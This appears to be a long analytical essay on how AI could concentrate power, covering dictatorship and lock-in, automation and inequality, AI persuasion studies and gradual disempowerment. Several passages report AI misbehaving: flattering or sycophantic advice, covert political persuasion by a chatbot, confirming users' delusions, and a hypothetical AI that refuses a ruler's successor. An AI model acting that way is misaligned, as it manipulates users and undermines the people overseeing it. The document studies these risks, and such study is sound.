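Dictators also get bad advice from the people they appoint. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power later worse for him. The dictator therefore chooses advisers more for loyalty than for competence, and makes more mistakes. This is one reason to think that a loyal and truthful AI adviser would help dictators, as in RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario. It could also be competent, and could check officials' reports against satellite images or electricity use. But if a ruler keeps retraining the AI until it agrees with official doctrine, it too will tell him what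 he wants to hear.

False information is a greater problem for making policy than for catching dissidents. People can hide their opinions more easily than their faces or movements, so the police may break up a protest efficiently while the ruler doesn't know what caused it. Bad decisions don't necessarily bring a regime down, either. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, but the Communist Party stayed in power. A dictator with poor information and good surveillance could therefore do enormous harm for a long time.

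In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), legal scholar Scott Veitch gives a different reason why AI might make dictators less secure. He argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that the law cannot treat as either legal or illegal, because software is not a legal person and sanctions do not deter it. One of his examples is AI agents that run on blockchains and manage their own money. He thinks governments that build such AI into their basic functions will lose control over it, and that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies.

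This argument is about legal concepts, and it does not show that a dictator would be unable to control AI in practice. A dictator does not need to hold software legally responsible to cut the power to a datacentre. Veitch's point about dependence is stronger. If AI runs the police and the tax office, the ruler cannot easily switch it off, and a supplier or hacker who gains control of it could threaten the ruler. That might end one dictatorship without making anyone else freer.

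### What has ended dictatorships

Past dictatorships have ended in several ways. Some leaders died and left successors who relaxed their rule. Others lost the support of their generals or ministers. Crowds overthrew some governments when soldiers refused to shoot, and foreign armies defeated others, including Nazi Germany. Communist rule in Eastern Europe also weakened because people could see that other countries were freer and richer.

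AI is most likely to help a regime against popular revolt. Surveillance can stop protests early, and automated forces loyal to the regime would not refuse to shoot. But technology has helped both sides before. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* describes how social media helped people remove four of the world's longest-ruling dictators, in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen, before other regimes learned to use digital technology for control. Xu mentions that Syria's government used digital tools to spy on its citizens. That government still fell to rebels in December 2024.

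AI could also make it harder for a ruler's allies to turn against him. Xu points out that digital surveillance reduces dictators' reliance on soldiers and on a large bureaucracy of human agents, either of which might threaten them. The ruler could use the same tools to watch ministers and generals. But somebody has to manage these tools, and a security chief who controls what the ruler sees would be a dangerous rival. The ruler would be safer if the tools were managed by an AI that obeyed only him.

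Succession is harder to deal with. Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter on totalitarianism gave it particular weight because the Soviet Union and China both became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died. He raised the possibility that medicine might one day remove the problem by keeping a dictator alive. AI could contribute to such medicine, or it could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death. The second would require a system that refuses to obey the ruler's successor. The successor and everyone who expects to serve him would have good reason to block such a system while the ruler was still alive.

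Better surveillance at home does not remove foreign enemies or the example of life abroad. Filters can hide other countries for a while, but only world domination, or an understanding among dictatorships that together control the world, would remove both. A winner-take-all contest matters most here because a dictatorship that won it completely would be the bad singleton Bostrom described, with no outside rivals left to correct it.

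### Lasting longer and lasting forever

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes humanity can recover from and permanent ones. It puts AI-enabled control over hundreds of millions of people in the first group and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove in the second.

Suppose a dictatorship faces five independent threats, such as revolt and defeat in war, and each has a 1 percent chance of ending it in any year. The total chance is about 5 percent a year. If AI removes four of the threats, the total falls to 1 percent a year.

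| Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |

Removing four out of five threats makes the regime last five times as long on average. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but the regime would still almost certainly end within 1,000 years. A regime that faces any constant yearly risk of ending, however small, will end eventually.

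The result changes if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every ten years as the regime improves its defences. The chance that the regime ever ends is then only about 18 percent. To become permanent, a regime would therefore have to keep reducing this risk quickly, which no dictatorship has managed.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could allow a regime to achieve lock-in, meaning that its rule becomes very hard or impossible to reverse. Human institutions change over time because people die, forget, disagree and reinterpret the founders' wishes. Digital information, however, can be copied exactly, and error correction can repair damaged copies. A regime could therefore preserve a detailed record of its aims, along with AI systems that understand them, and use both to check every later AI system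 before giving it any power. Such a regime would not face succession crises or lose its commitment to those aims as generations changed.

The institution would also have to be safe from outsiders. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years or more. They argue that AGI would make this technically feasible, not that anyone will do it. The institution need not be a dictatorship, since people could use the same methods to preserve a constitution.

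One objection is that the argument assumes a very reliable solution to alignment. The systems that check their successors would have to remain faithful through countless replacements, and a fault they all shared could pass every check. Specifying the regime's aims is also difficult. Rigid instructions will eventually run into a situation nobody foresaw, but if the AI may reinterpret them, the regime can drift again. Finnveden and his co-authors propose that AI familiar with the founders' thinking settle such cases. This might work if the founders agreed with one another, but a ruling group could split at the outset over what to preserve. Rulers might also want to keep the power to change their minds.

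The claim that a regime could last a million years is also impossible to test. A regime with the same chance of ending every year would have even odds of lasting that long only if that chance were below about one in 1.4 million. Nobody can rule out unknown dangers with that much confidence. But a regime could last for thousands of years without being strictly permanent, and the objections are weaker against that possibility.

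If a regime does become safer over time, its opponents have their best chance early. In the example where the yearly risk halves every decade, half of the total risk to the regime comes in its first ten years. Waiting for an old dictator to die has sometimes worked, but opponents of such a regime who wait could miss the period when resistance is most likely to succeed.

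## How automation could deepen inequality and end people's bargaining power

People could lose much of their power without any repression if employers no longer needed their work and governments no longer needed their taxes. Automation would affect incomes first. When a machine replaces a worker, the money that went to wages goes to the machine's owner. This lowers the labour share, which is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and company shares.

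### From wages to capital income

Suppose the richest tenth of a country earn 30 percent of all wages and 70 percent of all income from capital. If the labour share is 60 percent, they receive 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46 percent of national income. If the labour share falls to 20 percent, they receive 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 62 percent, even though they own the same fraction of capital as before.

The other nine tenths would not necessarily become poorer. Their share of national income falls from 54 to 38 percent, so they break even if automation makes the economy 42 percent larger. But their wages fall from 42 to 14 percent of national income, and the economy would have to triple for those wages to stay level. Within this group, people with savings could do well while people who live only on wages lose badly. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about 25 percent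 of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no stocks in 2022.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers to operate them. As the rich accumulated capital, each extra machine earned less and workers became more valuable, which limited inequality. But if robots can do the work, extra machines no longer need extra workers, and inequality is no longer limited in this way.

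The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same return, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75, above the highest national figure on record, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect an even higher figure, because AI will mostly benefit company shares, whose ownership has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, while poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses.

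Differences in saving would then widen the gap. If two equally rich families earn 20 percent a year on their capital, and one reinvests all its returns while the other spends half, the first will have almost 14 times as much capital as the second after 30 years. Today the second family's children could catch up by earning high wages, but in a fully automated economy they could not. Large investors also have better investment opportunities. Private companies, which are closed to most small investors, hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

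### When wages fall and when they hold

Wages could still rise while the labour share falls. To work out when this would happen, Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In their model, AI automates the tasks that need the least computing first and moves steadily up the ranking. The economy needs all the tasks, so people who do what machines cannot yet do are scarce and well paid.

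Automation has opposing effects on people whose work machines cannot yet do. It raises demand for their work by making the economy more productive, but it also displaces other workers, who then compete with them for jobs. Wages keep rising if investment in new machines keeps up with automation. If it does not, there are too few machines to do every task that could be automated, so people still do some of those tasks, and wages are no higher than the cost of using a machine instead.

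| Scenario | What AI automates | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | They grow about as fast as the economy, at 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always need people | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

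By Korinek and Suh's numbers, a collapse leaves the wage at a little over a third of its starting level. In the two AGI scenarios, it stays there while the economy grows 18 percent a year.

If some tasks always need people, the effect on wages depends on how fast automation proceeds. Let a be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that AI automates each year. With the same numbers, long-run wages grow by 2a percent a year if a is below 9, and by 2(18 − a) percent if a is between 9 and 18. If a is above 18, wages eventually collapse. Automating 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year would raise wages by 10 percent a year, while automating 15 percent would raise them by only 6 percent. The thresholds depend on the assumed numbers, but in this model automation can help workers for decades and then hurt them.

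In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that after AGI arrives, AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. People still earn wages, because computing power is scarce and each worker saves some of it. But nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have AI do the same job. This limit also applies to work that people might keep, such as hospitality and live performance. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

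Suppose there are four billion workers and replacing each one takes 10^18 calculations a second, at the high end of estimates for a human brain. Replacing them all would then take 4 × 10^27 calculations a second. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity today at about 10^21. If it grew to 4 × 10^29, workers would receive at most about 1 percent of all income.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. But the starting point for this comparison is an economy with no computing power at all. Today's workers earn more than they could with their bare hands because machines do part of the job, so wages could still fall far below their current level. The result is therefore compatible with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages collapse to exactly what a person could produce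 without machines. Restrepo's guarantee also covers only total wages, not each worker's, and it fails if people must compete with AI for other scarce resources such as land.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share of income can fall without reaching zero. Reaching zero would require either that people have no advantage left in any work or that capital grow forever. Capital grows only while it earns enough to replace worn-out and outdated machines and to reward people for saving. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, capital must earn 33 percent a year to keep growing, however much of it already exists. If it earns less, it stops growing, perhaps when its owners receive 70 or 80 percent of income.

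Korinek and Suh assume, rather than measure, that machines in a fully automated economy earn 50 percent a year before wear and tear, which is enough to pass Albrecht's test. Albrecht's argument is a good reason to doubt that workers would end up with nothing. It is much less reassuring about inequality, because the richest tenth would receive 62 percent of income if capital's share were 80 percent.

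### What employment figures show so far

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

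At most, these studies show that employers now want fewer beginners in some occupations, which is far from the scenario in which most people's work loses its value. The Canadian result also suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, explains part of the fall in hiring.

The results are still what one would expect at the start of what Drago and Laine call "pyramid replacement" in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They predict that companies will first stop hiring at entry level and then lay off people at higher and higher levels. A calm labour market is not strong evidence against this process, because wages in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario rise slightly before they collapse. If experienced workers' wages fell, or labour's share of income fell for several years in many countries, that would be much better evidence that the process had begun.

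### The intelligence curse

People who have lost their wages could still live well if somebody paid them an income. Drago and Laine think powerful institutions would have little reason to pay it. They compare AI to oil, because in many oil-rich countries the government relies on oil revenue and neglects its people. Economists call this the resource curse. A government funded by income tax gains from good schools, roads and courts, because they help people earn more and pay more tax. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would gain little from educating people whose work nobody needed.

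In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5 percent in the United States. Drago would say the curse had taken hold once these figures looked more like those of oil states.

Oil states differ greatly, however. Drago cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think such rulers spend on their people when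 they see a threat to their power. If so, people's income under an AI-funded autocrat would depend on whether they could still threaten him.

Norway is the best-known exception. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2012) gives as reasons for its success early industrialisation and the long democratic tradition and capable civil service it had before it found oil. The state also took a large part in producing oil and taxed the income from it heavily (Listhaug, 2005, *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*). According to *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner), the United States and Canada also stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise, and the political resource curse may exist only at certain times or in certain places.

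These cases are encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI revenue arrives. But they test only part of the theory, because no government has yet been able to do without nearly all its people. Oil gave Norway's government money that did not come from wages, but it did not replace Norwegian teachers, soldiers and engineers. Most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so the state still needed them.

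### Why elites shared power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites gave industrial workers the vote because the workers could organise and threaten revolution, and a promise of better treatment was not enough. Elites could break such a promise once the unrest had passed, but taking away the vote was much harder. If this is right, people whose work has no value will lose the power that won them the vote. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly describes the welfare state as a response to the threat of socialist revolution. He thinks elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, once workers had lost this power. He presents this as a possible catastrophe, not the most likely outcome.

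Elites may have had other motives. Governments that needed large armies had a reason to reward soldiers, and parties extended the vote to people they expected to support them. AI could remove the reason to reward soldiers, but parties would still compete for votes as long as elections mattered.

Keeping a right may also require less power than winning it. Retired people do little paid work, but governments in rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. This is good evidence that people don't need to do economically valuable work to receive large transfers. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and ending elections would require the help of soldiers and officials who have parents and can vote themselves.

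Trammell and Patel agree that democracy would not be safe by default, but think it could survive if labour lost its value. They argue that people have real power if they are necessary for production or able to do serious damage, and that AI might make more people able to do such damage. Society might find a way to give people enough destructive power to demand a say in government but not enough to destroy the world. This is a weak foundation for democracy, because the same power would be available to terrorists. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Jan Kulveit's objection that ordinary people's threats would not work against much more capable AI systems.

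### Comfort without influence

Strikes give workers influence because other people lose something when work stops. If a tenth of all workers stop work, output falls by roughly a tenth of the labour share. That is a fall of 6 percent if the labour share is 60 percent, 2 percent if it is 20 percent, and 0.1 percent if it is 1 percent. Small groups such as dock workers can do more damage, but only while employers cannot replace them. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

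People who live on government payments have no labor or income tax to withhold. Suppose a government pays every adult $60,000 a year from taxes on AI companies. These people may be much better off than most people are today. But if the government cancels an election, they cannot strike or refuse to pay income tax, while the government can stop the payments to anyone who protests. Better living conditions don't necessarily give people political power. Oman's population, for example, became much healthier without gaining control over its ruler.

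If elections still work, people who receive government payments have influence through their votes. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the dividend became a major issue in the next election for governor.

Mowshowitz regards any transfer to people who have lost their leverage as charity, whether it comes from the state or from rich individuals. In a very rich world, even a tiny tax could pay for everyone to live well. He would happily accept that some people own galaxies if he could have a long and comfortable life, though he recognises that great wealth tends to become political power. On this view, poverty may be easier to solve than political inequality, because ending poverty takes only modest generosity from those in control, while political equality requires them to give up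 some of that control.

### Inequality between countries

Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. Trammell and Patel explain that this happened because poor countries had many people who could quickly become more productive with imported machines and methods. If a poor country's income per person starts at a tenth of a rich country's and grows by 5 percent a year while the rich country's grows by 2 percent, it will reach almost a third of the rich country's after 40 years. But if machines no longer need workers, a large workforce will not attract machines, and the poor country may stay at a tenth.

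Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are already building datacentres in the Gulf because of its oil. But payments for natural resources make up only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa. These countries could still become richer in absolute terms. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that economic growth has reduced poverty in developing countries, and that AI may speed up growth.

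Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, argue that people in the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, could be shut out well before machines can do their jobs. If AI decides who gets loans, contracts and insurance, it will favour people whose identity and transactions it can check. For example, a lender's AI might refuse a loan to a street trader who is paid in cash and has no records. Her business would then stay informal and produce no records to support her next application. AI could also help such traders get loans, by making it cheap to assess them from photographs of stock or handwritten accounts. Lechuga López and Lara describe how exclusion might happen but do not measure how often it does.

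Lechuga López and Lara describe three futures. In the best, everyone has expert medical advice and teaching, wherever they live. In the worst, rich countries no longer need poor countries' workers or markets and are interested only in their land and minerals. Lechuga López and Lara think the most likely future is a more unequal version of the present, in which the elites of poor countries stay connected to the world economy and other people there slowly drop out of it.

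International inequality is harder to correct than inequality within a country. An unemployed Kenyan can't vote for a tax on an American AI company, as an unemployed American can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing datacentres and chip production across democratic countries, which would give more governments a tax base and some leverage. This would still leave out most poor countries unless somebody paid to build datacentres there.

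### Taxes and shared ownership

Trammell and Patel think that a highly progressive, globally coordinated tax on capital is essentially the only way to limit inequality after full automation. In the example where the labour share falls to 20 percent, a tax of one third on all capital income, shared equally among everyone, would bring the richest tenth's share of national income back down from 62 to 46 percent.

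That calculation leaves out the effect on investment. Albrecht argues that people would save less, firms would have fewer machines and wages would fall, so workers would bear much of the tax. International coordination would not prevent this, because savers could still respond by spending their money. The objection is strong while most people live on wages, but weaker when wages are a small part of income, because the payments could then be worth more than the lost wages.

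Taxing capital could still slow growth a lot. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, a tax of one third on the return on capital, after wear and tear, would lower growth from 18 to about 11 percent a year. In the long run, a smaller tax on a faster-growing economy would pay people more. A low tax is therefore a good way to keep people comfortable, but it does little to stop a few owners from gaining power.

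The other taxes have similar limits:

- A tax on consumption does not discourage saving, but owners can go on accumulating capital and the power that comes with it.
- A tax on large inheritances probably discourages saving less than a tax on living people's wealth, though it would raise little if the rich stopped dying.
- A tax on land and minerals cannot drive them abroad, but it cannot raise more than the roughly 5 percent of income that they earn.

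Owners can also move their investments to countries with lower taxes, and faster growth would let them do so sooner. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, that country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At a 100 percent return, this would take a year at most. The low-tax country might then become too powerful for other countries to pressure.

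Shared ownership avoids part of this problem, because a public fund can own shares in foreign companies without taxing them. A fund that held a third of all capital and divided the income equally would have the same effect on incomes as the one-third tax. Its shareholder votes could also restrain companies' executives, but whoever ran the fund would control those votes. A government that drew its revenue from such a fund would need its citizens less, which is the problem Drago and Laine describe. Norway's experience suggests that a fund is safest when strong democratic institutions already exist.

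Giving shares directly to individuals would spread control more widely, but poor people might sell them, so the law would have to prevent sales or require repeated issues of new shares. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Drago and Laine want AI that assists people instead of replacing them and that eventually answers to individual users. People might then have something to sell and a way to defend their interests, but only if their AI is nearly as good as what large companies use.

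A country could also reserve certain jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also help workers, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output. Reserved jobs would preserve more of people's political influence than payments would, at least if they include judges, police officers and soldiers who can refuse an order. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep labour essential forever is hopeless, and a country that tried alone would fall behind its rivals.

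All these measures require a government that is able and willing to collect taxes and enforce property rights. Mowshowitz criticises economists for assuming that today's property rights would survive such a change. A citizen's share in a public fund has value only if courts protect it, so measures to share wealth depend on measures to limit political power.

### What a race adds

Automation alone would cause most of these effects, including the loss of bargaining power and the end of catch-up growth, no matter how many companies supplied the AI.

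| Effect | Without a race | What a race could add |
|---|---|---|
| Lower labour share | Follows once AI replaces most labour | It happens sooner |
| Falling wages | Depends on how investment compares with automation | Less time for investment to keep up |
| Concentrated ownership | Rich people save more and earn higher returns | One company or country may take most of the profit |
| Weak bargaining power | Follows when nobody needs people's work | Less time to build protections |
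| Difficulty taxing capital | Owners can move investment abroad | Governments fear slowing their own AI companies |

Wages depend most on how quickly automation comes. In Korinek and Suh's model, the same automation can raise wages if it comes slowly but make them collapse if it comes quickly. A race between many companies could also help ordinary people, because competition lowers the price of AI and leaves less profit for its owners. One company takes most of the gain only if it escapes that competition.

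Carvalho expects governments in a race with rival states to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, which would help those companies buy up other industries. Fear of a rival could also make a government unwilling to tax them. But countries already compete for investment, so they would have to agree on taxing capital even without a race to AGI.

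## How people could lose control over their own decisions

Taxes and shared ownership could keep people comfortable after automation, but people could still lose control over their decisions. Suppose a town votes on whether to allow a datacentre. One resident votes for it because her chatbot's owner has set it to give her only the arguments in favour. Another asks the chatbot how to vote and follows its advice. A third studies the plans and votes against, but the council depends so heavily on the company proposing the datacentre that it approves it whatever the result.

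These residents have lost different things. One was manipulated, one handed over her decision, and one has a vote that no longer influences the institution it should control. Manipulation and ignored votes always reduce autonomy, the ability to form one's own aims and act on them. Handing over a decision may not, since people rely on doctors and accountants without losing control of their lives. The remedies also differ, since better information would help the resident who was manipulated but not the one whose vote has no effect.

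### How well chatbots persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

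Whether persuasive AI concentrates power depends partly on what makes a model persuasive. Training methods can matter more than size, which limits the advantage of those who own the largest models. A tenfold increase in computing power for training added only about 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently after the initial stage, were 3.5 points apart. A small open model rose from about 6 points to about 9, as good as the older GPT-4o, with the help of a second model trained to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most. Political groups without much computing power could therefore have persuasive AI too. Giving the models personal information about each participant never added more than one point, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring messages to individuals.

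The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence, but it also made some models less accurate. The share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

AI has beaten expert human persuaders in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the number of claims it can make, whether or not they are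 true, and people could hardly tell when it was wrong.

When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A changed opinion is also a poor guide to what somebody will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points in experiments with 14,779 people. It found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated.

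### Persuasion outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, researchers arranged for people to have a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for a suitable moment to persuade. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

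Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. During the eight weeks, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten users in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. This rarity explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect among users who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

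Users also rated the quietly persuasive chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a long political argument.

This is the best evidence on covert persuasion in ordinary use, but it doesn't settle how much a company could influence an election. The estimated shift of 1 point has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. If every voter used the same chatbot, a real shift of 1 point would change the gap between two candidates by 2 points. The experiment also covered only one issue for eight weeks. A company could slant its model's answers on many subjects for years, although outside auditors would then have more chances to detect it.

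The conclusion also depends on users being able to leave. If one company had no serious competitors, or a government allowed only one chatbot, the chatbot's owner could persuade people openly without losing them to a rival. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that suppliers could gain power even if all political campaigns had equal access to the best models, because a supplier decides which positions its AI will argue for. Persuasion is therefore more dangerous after somebody has won the contest than while several companies compete for users.

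### Relying on AI for personal decisions

People can also give up their own judgement without anyone trying to change their minds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. The team calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. Losing a skill does not count on its own, because someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where they want.

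A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was reality distortion, such as Claude confirming a delusion or making up information. It occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

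In some of these conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had taken actions that didn't match their values in 0.018 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

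The study has no comparison group, so it does not show whether these users would have done better with advice from friends or an internet forum. It looks at single conversations, which makes long-term dependence hard to see. Claude itself did the classifying, and more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The results show that AI sometimes replaces people's judgement on personal matters, but they do not measure how much control people have lost over their lives or their governments.

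More worryingly, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than usual. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar pattern with AI that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. People who discussed a conflict with such AI became less willing to repair it, yet they trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings, or competes for their time, therefore has a reason to make AI that weakens their judgement. Competition protects users from propaganda they dislike, but it does not stop this flattery because users enjoy it.

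### Why competitors remove people from decisions

Organisations, by contrast, hand over decisions because people are slow. Suppose a bank takes 100 minutes to process a loan application, including ten minutes in which an employee checks the result. Removing the employee would save only a tenth of the time. If AI then does everything else 100 times as fast, the other 90 minutes shrink to less than one, and the check takes up over nine tenths of the total. Removing the employee would now make the process about 12 times as fast. The pressure to remove people therefore increases as the rest of the work speeds up, even if nobody thinks AI has better judgement.

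The bank will keep the employee if the mistakes she catches would cost it more than the business it loses by being slow. It has less reason to keep her if the mistakes hurt others, such as applicants it wrongly rejects. It might also keep her but give her only ten seconds for each case, so that she still makes the final decision in name but has no time to disagree.

Armed forces face the same pressure, with more at stake. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a country in an AI arms race may think it irresponsible not to adopt a superior system. As AI takes over more work, operations become too fast and complicated for people to supervise meaningfully. Generals who insist on understanding every decision might lose wars because of it.

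A rule that applied to every bank would remove this disadvantage, because no bank could gain customers by dismissing its checkers. Rival countries would need a treaty to do the same. The paper on military AI suggests that they might all benefit if people stayed in charge on every side, since fully autonomous systems could pursue military objectives without compassion. Compliance would be hard to verify, however, because an inspector can more easily confirm that an officer is present than that the officer's decision matters.

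### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many small replacements of this kind could permanently disempower humanity. They first published the argument in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their view, institutions serve people because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideologies spread only if people pass them on. This dependence has forced institutions to treat people at least tolerably, whatever their leaders wanted, but the pressure weakens if AI replaces people in these roles.

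In the economy, people lose their wages and then much of their influence over what companies produce. More and more economic activity could go into supplying AI with chips and electricity. In culture, AI writes the news, makes entertainment and keeps people company, so ideas can spread without benefiting anyone who holds them. One such idea might be to hand over power to AI as quickly as possible. In the state, taxes on AI profits replace taxes on work, which gives governments less reason to invest in their people, a problem called the intelligence curse. Politicians still pass laws, but they increasingly ask AI what to pass, how to write it and what existing law means.

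A loss in one area makes losses in the others more likely. Companies that profit from automation can pay for media and political campaigns in its favour. If these change public opinion, governments relax their rules, and automation speeds up. AI also helps the state influence what people believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. Eventually people may want to reverse the process but no longer be able to. Kulveit and colleagues think this could amount to an existential catastrophe and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

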